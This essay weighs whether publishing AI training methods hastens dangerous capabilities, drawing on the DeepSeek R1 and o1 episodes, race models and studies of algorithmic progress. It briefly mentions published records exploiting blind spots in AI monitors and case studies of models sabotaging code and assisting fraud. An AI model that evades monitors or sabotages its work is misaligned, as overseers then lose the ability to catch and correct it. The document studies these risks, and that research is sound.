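OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It kept the algorithm, the training problems and the amount of computing power secret. It also hid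 o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later, on January 20, 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the same exam, about as many as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had pre-trained. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions with one correct number and programming tasks with tests. The model made several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning each time. A program rewarded the attempts that reached the right answer in the right format, and training made similar attempts more likely.

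The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step of the four correct attempts more likely and every step of the others less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. PPO usually trains another large network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO saves computing power by using the group average instead.

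This method doesn't require people to write or rank the reasoning. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with this method alone, and its accuracy on the exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. Without any examples to copy, R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try a different approach when one failed. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and added more training at the end, including some RLHF, which used reward models based on human preferences.

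### What secrecy delayed and what publication added

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was brief. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google released one in December 2024. None of the three could have learned the method from DeepSeek's R1 paper, which came out in January 2025.

OpenAI may have gained more from secrecy before it announced o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people think led to o1. If OpenAI already had the main idea by then, its rivals took about a year to catch up. Once OpenAI showed o1 to the public, its rivals knew that large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked and was worth funding.

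The 130-day gap is also not a good estimate of rediscovery time, because DeepSeek had already done related work when o1 appeared. It had published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek seemed to have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if it had, DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden it.

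The R1 paper mainly helped groups that were further behind, and they used it quickly. Within four days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number game. Within about a week, Hugging Face had started a project to reconstruct the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released. Alibaba's Qwen3 in April and the French company Mistral's Magistral in June both used GRPO. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models within five weeks of the paper, probably too soon for it to have influenced them much.

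DeepSeek also reported failing to get good results from two more complicated techniques. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used something like this, so the paper probably saved them months of work.

But they could have learned much of this without DeepSeek. Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and its report also described reinforcement learning on checkable problems without those two techniques. If DeepSeek had kept its paper private, other developers would still have had a similar recipe that day. Few examples of simultaneous discovery are as clear, and this one suggests that publishing the R1 paper made little difference by itself.

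DeepSeek's release of R1's weights is different, because Moonshot AI did not release the weights of Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the exam problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model. A small developer therefore gained more from being able to train on R1's outputs than from knowing how DeepSeek had trained R1.

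Followers who had the method still had far less computing power than the leading developers. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3, and many companies could afford that. Further progress is much more expensive. OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 suggest that accuracy on the exam rose from about 26% to 88% as the company used 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, or about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

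As with ChatGPT, much of the reaction was to the product. A week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors saw that a Chinese company could match o1 cheaply. R1's quality, its low price and DeepSeek's free app would have alarmed them even if the company had never explained GRPO. If R1 intensified the race between the United States and China, the paper probably contributed little.

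### Why the cases don't settle the question

RLHF was public for more than five years before ChatGPT made it commercially decisive, while rivals matched o1 within months although OpenAI had published no method. This difference may reflect when the two methods appeared, so it doesn't establish that products spread methods and papers hardly matter. In 2017 no language model was good enough to gain much from human feedback, as Christiano's disappointing prototype showed. By 2024 several companies had strong language models, experienced staff and a lot of money. They might now adopt the method in a paper as useful as the 2017 one within weeks.

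Christiano and several of his co-authors both worked at frontier developers and published their research. Of the four combinations of employment and publication, this is the one in which the effects of the two are hardest to separate. DeepSeek's researchers were trying to build a more capable model, so their paper is weak evidence about the side effects of safety research. Neither case involves a safety researcher at a university or non-profit who published an important training method without a developer's backing.

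Both methods are famous because they worked. Thousands of other papers on training methods had little effect, and an average over all of them would make publication look much safer than R1 or RLHF does. The two cases could also understate the risk of publication by making secrecy look less effective than it is. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 looks ineffective because DeepSeek and others caught up. But outsiders can't count methods that a company has kept private for years and nobody else has found, because they don't know those methods exist.

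## Whether withholding results lowers risk

When a developer keeps a training method private, its rivals go without it for a while, but the developer still uses it. Bensinger and Soares nevertheless prefer private capabilities work to published work. Their preference depends on the assumptions that developers would work equally fast whether or not they published, and that nobody would have used the withheld results to prevent harm. Either assumption could be wrong.

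### Three policies on publication

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for instance through more efficient training. Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Research on "alignment capabilities" looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests how well those methods work. Anthropic counts RLHF, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, as alignment capabilities research, so its policy against publishing covers better reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the one DeepSeek published, but not RLHF itself.

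Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. ChatGPT's launch alarmed competitors far more than OpenAI's papers had, so holding back a product may have done more to slow the race between AI developers than holding back papers.

Anthropic's current practice looks similar. Its *Voluntary commitments* mentions sharing some of its findings on emerging risks, such as AI that carries out AI research. The company still publishes safety work on its *Alignment Science Blog*, including a July 2026 study of a pre-training method that confines knowledge with harmful uses to parts of a model that a developer can switch off. But its redactions to METR's October assessment show that secrecy now extends beyond methods to measurements of how fast the company is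 progressing.

A company that withholds its papers can still help its rivals by selling them a model that is good at AI research. In 2026 Anthropic tried to avoid this by limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software for pre-training, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Critics objected that Anthropic hadn't told users about the limits and that they might hinder outside evaluators. Anthropic then backed down, as *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports.

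Google DeepMind withholds research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers must wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*. The head of the startup Iris.ai warned that the rules would stifle innovation,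 which someone who wants AI progress to slow down would consider a benefit.

MIRI adopted a stricter policy in November 2018, although it had no frontier model to protect. It kept its new research results private unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because of an expected benefit to safety. MIRI feared that its ideas might advance capabilities. It also wanted its researchers to think without having to judge at every step whether an idea was safe to share. At the end of 2020, it announced that this research had largely failed. Outsiders can't judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure, because they haven't seen the work.

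A developer such as Anthropic or DeepMind can keep a method private and still use it in its next model, unlike MIRI, whose private methods went into no one's products. Withholding by a developer therefore slows only the other developers, and it delays the first dangerous system only if one of them would have built it.

### Why secrecy can speed up a race

A developer gains more from making a discovery first if its rivals can't copy it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the consequences in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). His model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for capabilities research. Using more gets the developer to the end of this period sooner, but leaves less time for safety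 research and so raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business.

In the model, three competing developers devote half their computing power to capabilities research and finish in 18 months. If one rule bound all three and maximised their joint profits, they would devote only 0.06% and take 69 months. They would still finish, because computing power doubles every six months.

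| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help win the market | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Developers race because one that arrives early is more likely to win the market, and because most of the danger it creates falls on the others. Let V be the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival would rise if the whole industry took a month longer. Each of the three developers causes a third of the danger, so one that speeds up by a month costs everyone V/3. In return it gets its profits a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% in the model, and better odds of winning the market, which are worth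 2.5%. It speeds up as long as

V/3 < 0.25% + 2.5%, which means V < 8.25%

Under a common rule the developers all speed up together, so none of them gains on the others. They weigh the whole danger against the benefit of earlier profits, and speed up only if

V < 0.25%

Racing developers therefore accept 33 times as much danger for each month they save.

Now suppose that all three publish every capabilities finding immediately. A developer's discoveries help its rivals as much as itself, so it can't get ahead, and the 2.5% disappears. It also does only a third of the shared research. The extra work that would have brought its own finish forward by a month now brings everyone's forward by a third of a month, so it gains only a third of 0.25%. It still costs everyone V/3. It speeds up only if

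V/3 < 0.25%/3, which means V < 0.25%

This is the same condition as under the common rule. Complete and immediate publication would slow the developers to the 69-month pace without anyone ordering them to.

This result seriously challenges the assumption that secrecy is safer, but it depends on developers believing in the danger. A chief executive who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero would see little reason to slow down even without competitors. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

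With a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, developers don't choose the assumed pace, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimate was 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general, but many researchers would probably consider even his lower-risk case too pessimistic.

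The model also leaves out the main way publication can do harm, which is by speeding up research. In the model, three developers who share everything progress no faster than one working alone, but in practice they would avoid repeating one another's experiments. The speedup would hardly matter if developers published everything, because those who wanted to go slowly could do less research. If they published only some of their work, they would keep racing, and every published method would help them go faster.

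### Delays, private research and foreign rivals

No frontier developer publishes everything immediately. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by about 2.5, so a six-month lead multiplies them by about 1.6. If DeepMind's embargo gave it a six-month lead over two equal rivals, its chance of winning the market would rise from 33% to 44%, compared with 55% for a one-year lead. A six-month embargo can therefore preserve about half the advantage of a year's secrecy, which would still give developers a strong reason to race.

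A developer that publishes selectively will probably hold back the results that would help its rivals most, as DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers is designed to do. Gan notes that private research gives developers a reason to speed up again, but he gives no figures for partial publication. Partial publication could be worse than publishing everything or publishing nothing, because developers would still gain from being first and would also learn some of one another's methods. Differences in computing power could have a similar effect, since a developer with twice as many chips as its rivals could get ahead even if everyone used the same published methods.

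One developer can't slow the race just by publishing its own work, because its rivals would have its findings as well as their own and would still gain by beating it. By Gan's figures, one company also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A single safety researcher has even less influence on the race, so the model gives her no reason to publish a better training method, though it is a reason to doubt Bensinger and Soares's hope that an industry in which nobody published would be safer.

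Foreign rivals make publication riskier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a country that is six months behind the leader and does some research of its own. Learning from the leader closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Because there is less to learn as the gap narrows, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, rather than six.

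If the leader's developers slowed to the 69-month pace, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research progresses half as fast as the leader's. So even if publication persuaded every American developer to slow down, a less careful foreign developer could take the lead, and sooner than 13.6 months if the published papers helped it catch up.

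Secrecy towards the follower gives the leader time to slow down safely. In one scenario in Gan's simulation, the leader pauses capabilities work for 12 months but continues its safety research, and the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 29%. If secrecy halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the same pause would leave a 25% risk. The leader could also pause for about 15 months without losing its lead, which would lower the risk to 18%. Most of the reduction comes from the longer pause, so a leader that used the extra time to race ahead would lose most of the benefit of secrecy.

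Withholding papers would not halve what a follower learns, because the follower also learns from products, former employees and stolen files. Gan infers the 81% figure from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version of the calculation, a four-month lag gives 94% and an eight-month lag gives 58%.

Secrecy about safety does much more harm in this model than secrecy about capabilities. Suppose the first country to finish can't end the danger from the other, so both keep going until they finish. Even if the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, the risk is 94%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk falls to 47%. A leader that can choose what to publish should therefore share its safety results, even with a rival from which it hides its training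 methods.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

People who publish dangerous findings often argue that defenders need them. This argument is common in computer security, and AI researchers borrowed it after OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when it holds. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if they didn't already have the knowledge, an effective defence exists, and people can adopt it easily.

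Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers may well find a flaw on their own, so they learn little when it is published. The software's maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other kinds of knowledge are much less useful for defence. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters against one.

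Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and no software update can change that. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, and attackers could use it to find fakes that go unnoticed. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the articles that passed were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases where misuse is a danger.

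Their argument concerns deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science, so it isn't enough to decide whether a general capabilities result is worth publishing. Like the centrifuge design, a more efficient training method makes a powerful system cheaper to build without showing anyone how to control it. But defenders can use a more capable model to find software flaws or monitor other models, whereas a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on who has the chips and how quickly each side acts.

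The comparison with software flaws works better for some safety findings. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a set of records that exploit blind spots in AI monitors. Developers can use these records to find and fix the same weaknesses in their own monitors, much as a software company fixes a flaw. An attacker could also learn from them, so a short delay in publication while developers fixed their monitors would be sensible.

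Delays make sense in computer security because they give someone time to prepare a defence. One of the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month. DeepMind's embargo lasts about six months, but it gives Google time to profit from a method and doesn't require anyone to use that time to make the method safer. To defend against loss of control, developers would need a reliable way to align the models that a new method makes possible. Nobody knows how to do that yet, so no fixed delay is certain to be long enough.

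Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups find a dangerous method and each publishes because it expects the others to, the method is released even though no single paper makes much difference.

In Gan's model, everyone is safer if all developers publish everything, but a developer that publishes alone mainly helps its rivals. An author deciding about one paper still needs to know its counterfactual effect, because she can't make the other developers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field is more useful to people who set rules for many authors, such as conference organisers or research managers at a large company.

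### What outsiders lose

A company can disclose how dangerous its model is without disclosing how the model was trained, but companies that withhold one often withhold the other. Google published a six-page safety summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a public preview of the model. British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the summary lacked detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google could have confirmed this without telling competitors anything about how to train a model.

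Outsiders could at least test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they can't test a model that its developer never releases. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected companies to release them. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such models for internal use.

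Twelve of the researchers mentioned that releasing such a model could help competitors, and ten mentioned that the company might gain more by using its chips for its own research. Ten mentioned the need for revenue, which favours release. If the majority is right, outsiders will have fewer products to judge the companies' progress by, so research papers and safety reports will matter more.

Commercial secrecy can also suppress safety findings. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* ("DeepMind delays publishing AI research to give Google a competitive advantage") reports that DeepMind blocked a paper suggesting that Gemini was less capable or less safe than GPT-4. It also reports that DeepMind blocked a study of security flaws in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would see the study as an attack. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research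 for competitive advantage* also mentions papers on weaknesses in both companies' models. A person close to DeepMind said that the company doesn't block security research but gives companies time to fix flaws before it publishes them.

Judging by their descriptions, a rival could not have learned how to train a better model from either of the blocked papers. A developer can publish such work, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when its researchers released case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

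Contracts can silence researchers as well. Some DeepMind staff in Britain found contract clauses that forbid them to criticise Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). British law overrides such a clause when a worker discloses certain dangers in the public interest, but one employee feared the clause would intimidate people anyway. Google said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it has removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts but not from existing ones. Researchers who withhold training methods for safety don't need such a clause, because they can keep a method secret and still criticise their employer.

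Strict rules can spread the knowledge they are meant to protect if they drive researchers away. El Balad reports that several researchers left DeepMind over the changes, and that one of them described being unable to publish as the end of a research career. Any who join a competitor may bring it results that would not have been published.

Secrecy may also concentrate power. Six of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried that whoever automated AI research first could get far ahead of everyone else, and one feared that the winner would control AI development permanently. Gan's model suggests that having fewer developers lowers risk, because two developers race less than three and are less likely to cause a catastrophe. If secrecy drove one of three developers out of the race, the risk in his model would fall from 75% to 53%. But his model includes only catastrophes that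 would destroy the developers' own businesses, so a future in which one company survived and dominated everyone else would count as a success.

### Sharing with a few trusted groups

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by showing sensitive work to a few people who don't train competing models. Evaluators usually need to know what a model can do and how its developer controls it, but they often don't need the full training recipe. In October 2025 Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an independent review by METR. The report judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work.

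In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted some passages but promised to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good way to check whether secrecy is protecting the public or only the company. But the public must still trust reviewers the company has given access, and METR's experience in October shows that even a reviewer who has seen the evidence may be unable to publish it.

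A law could require developers to give outsiders access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for each company to have an independent auditor or evaluator. But as Gan points out, it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

For safety findings, developers could more closely follow the way computer security researchers disclose flaws. If DeepMind discovers a flaw in ChatGPT, it can tell OpenAI privately, allow a month for repairs and then publish. A fixed deadline would prevent either company from suppressing the finding. Training methods need different treatment, because a developer like OpenAI could use one to build a more capable model. A researcher who thinks her method would also help safety work could first show it to a few alignment researchers under embargo and ask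 them to look for the safety benefit.

Sharing capabilities findings only among American developers would probably be hard to sustain, although in Gan's model it would remove their reasons to race without helping a foreign follower. Thousands of employees at several companies would have access to the findings, so leaks would be likely. Each company would also be tempted to keep its best discovery to itself, and the others would have little way of knowing. Competition law could be another obstacle, since even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

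A shared limit on capabilities research seems more practical. Companies would not have to reveal any findings, and inspectors can count chips and check their use much more easily than they can detect a hidden idea. A company could still try to cheat, so the limit would need enforcement.

Limited sharing does the least to reduce the concentration of power, because it adds only a few people to those who know. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, and several proposed requiring companies to report how far they have automated AI research. Anthropic worries that such figures could help others go faster. That is a reason to give governments more detail than the public, but not a good reason to give the public nothing. Voters would learn a great deal from a company's statement that AI does half of its research, and the statement would give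 rival engineers very little help in achieving the same.

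## Measurements of how published and private methods drive progress

Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because a method was published. The closest evidence comes from studies of what made models better, of contests in which people could or couldn't see one another's work, and of how quickly developers with fewer chips catch up. These studies give some idea of how large the effect of publication could be, but most don't separate it from the effect of employment.

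### Methods compared with computing power

Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they compare each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with the computing power that went into training it. They fitted this equation:

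log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(computing power) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

If a model answers a share y of the questions correctly, after a correction for guessing, its log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). Ten times as much computing power adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect is the improvement common to all developers' models over time. The developer effect is how much better one company's models do than those of small developers with the same computing power in the same period. The remainder is everything specific to one model.

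The equation can also convert each effect into an equivalent increase in computing power. At the same computing power, models from the last nine months of the data had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first year. A developer in the first year would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much computing power to match them. By the same calculation, Nvidia gets about 61 times as much out of its computing power as small developers do, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much.

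These factors are large, but computing power grew far more. The best score in the data rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra computing power contributed 2.9, the period effect 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computing power inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. By their equation, GPT-4.5 would still have scored about 73% without the shared progress since 2023.

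This comparison probably overstates the contribution of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out a few months before Llama 2, used about 26 times as much computing power. Starting from GPT-4 instead of Llama 2, computing power grew about 190-fold rather than 5,000-fold and contributed 1.8 rather than 2.9, which is still more than twice the contribution of shared progress. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess, but computing power still dominated when the MIT group left out all the models that depended on such guesses.

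The 7.5-fold estimate is less certain, because the same conversion gives only 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers and about 51 for the larger half of those models. The whole gain also appears before mid-2024. The later halt may not be related to the leading developers' growing secrecy, because the data leave out reasoning models such as o1, where much of the new work was going by then.

If the main result is right, even a complete halt to publication would have slowed the leading models only modestly in these years. The result also matters for employment, because a fundraiser who helps a frontier developer buy more chips may do more to hasten dangerous models than a researcher with a good training trick.

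### Why "shared" doesn't mean published

The 7.5 and the 61 don't separate the contribution of papers from that of secrets. The period effect, 7.5, includes everything that spreads between developers, such as engineers who change jobs, better public datasets, and text written by ChatGPT that other companies train on. The developer effect, 61, includes gains from published methods that only one company uses.

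Secrecy alone doesn't explain why Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest developer effects. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-like text written by OpenAI's models, and described the approach in papers. Nvidia also published its method for making its Minitron models, which was to cut down a larger model and train the result to imitate the original. The equation includes only the computing power used to train the smaller model, so part of Nvidia's 61-fold advantage comes from the uncounted computing power used to train the larger one. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about their training. Their estimated advantages are about tenfold and ninefold, but these estimates are so uncertain that they are consistent with no advantage at all.

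Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use computing power. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap arises because developers built some models for purposes other than MMLU-Pro. But a company's teams presumably have access to the same methods, so the gap also suggests that success depends heavily on how well people apply them. A rival that has read about a method in a paper may therefore still have to hire someone with the skill to apply it.

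Methods matter more to developers trailing the leader than to the leader itself. Among major developers, the computing power needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period studied. Gains shared across developers over time and differences between individual developers contributed about equally. For people who mainly fear misuse by less careful developers, the greater benefit to trailing developers adds to the case against publication.

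### How much came from a few papers

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also at MIT, tried to trace progress to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. The researchers removed modern features from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text equally well. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced.

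They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. It was about 77-fold at the scale typical of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at the scale typical of 2023. "Chinchilla" scaling, DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data, was worth another 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted was worth about 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360. Because such gains multiply, the group compares their logarithms:

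Transformer: ln(352) / ln(3,360) = 72%

Chinchilla: ln(3.7) / ln(3,360) = 16%

The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, and its cause is unknown. The transformer still accounts for 59% of the full 22,000 on the logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. When they varied the crucial growth rate by 25% up or down, the two inventions still accounted for most of the gains. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and better data, so it can't show whether recent progress is as concentrated.

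Google published the transformer in 2017, and growing computing power kept making it more valuable until at least 2023. The efficiency of the latest transformers rises about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because the later additions give the same twofold gain at every scale. If every developer had stopped publishing in 2018, they would have withheld at most 28% of the gains that the group could explain, and the transformer would still have become more useful. An author who judges her paper by what it does for this year's models could therefore underestimate its eventual effect.

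The 72% figure measures the value of the transformer, not the value of publishing it. Google could still have used the design if it had kept it private, and somebody else might have found it within a few years. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, came from a 2014 paper by Bengio and two other academics.

The study can't separate the effects of publication from those of employment either, because staff of Google and DeepMind wrote both of the decisive papers. There is no university version of the transformer paper to compare with Google's, and no case in which Google's researchers invented something equally good and kept it private. One could therefore blame employment, since Google paid for the work, or publication, since OpenAI could not have built GPT-3 as it did without reading about the result.

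Chinchilla also shows that a paper can slow its readers down. It corrected a 2020 paper in which OpenAI advised developers to put too much of their computing power into bigger models and too little into more data. If developers followed that advice, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, they were wasting almost three quarters of their computing power by 2023. DeepMind could have kept the correction private and let its rivals continue making the mistake. But the OpenAI paper had also helped persuade those rivals that large models were worth building.

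### Contests with and without disclosure

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes closer to comparing progress with and without publication, though in programming contests rather than AI development. Its data include 19 contests, with about 46,000 entries, to find good solutions to problems that no known method solves both quickly and perfectly. In the earlier contests, programmers could read and build on every entry. In later ones, the organisers hid entries for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in the same amount of time when they could see one another's work.

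The researchers compared open contests with the closed first days of later ones, and the closed and open phases of the same contest. The second comparison is more convincing because the problem stays the same. Records normally become rarer as a contest goes on, so a rise in records after the second day is hard to explain without the disclosure. But the disclosure also released two days of hidden ideas at once, so part of the rise may have been temporary.

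Yin and Wang explain the difference with a model in which people either start from scratch or refine one part of the best solution so far. Refinements succeed more often, but only people who can see the best solution can refine it. Yin and Wang expect the same pattern in frontier AI, with faster progress where developers release their methods, code or weights.

The effect is probably smaller in AI. A contestant whose rivals' entries are hidden works alone, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can learn from hundreds of colleagues, so a closed company already gets much of the benefit of openness. Few readers of a frontier developer's paper can afford to test a refinement at scale. The contest organisers also disclosed working programs, which is more like releasing a model's code and weights than publishing a paper. Finally, even a tiny improvement counts as a record, so 2.3 times as many records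 may mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress.

If the figure did apply in full, secrecy would cut algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 3^(1/2.3), or about 1.6-fold. If computing power still grew fivefold a year, overall growth would fall from 15-fold to about eightfold, and a capability that was five years away would take about six and a half years. That delay would be very valuable, but the estimate assumes that the whole industry moves from complete openness to complete secrecy. The leading developers already publish little, so they have much less left to withhold.

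Yin and Wang's results on who sets records are relevant to employment. In data-science contests with hidden entries, the current record holder's chance of setting the next record falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln(n), where n is the number of entries so far, while everyone else's falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Between the 100th entry and the 10,000th, the record holder's chance would halve, while everyone else's would fall by a factor of 100. Record holders may simply be better at the task, but they can also refine a solution that nobody else can see.

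If AI development works like this, secrecy makes it matter more where a talented engineer works. An outsider could add little to the frontier because she would have to beat methods she had never seen, while an employee of the leading company could improve on those methods from her first week. Developers that stop publishing may therefore reduce the harm from papers but increase the harm each capabilities researcher does by joining them.

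### Whether AI can rediscover a method

Rediscovery may get faster now that AI agents can help search for new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

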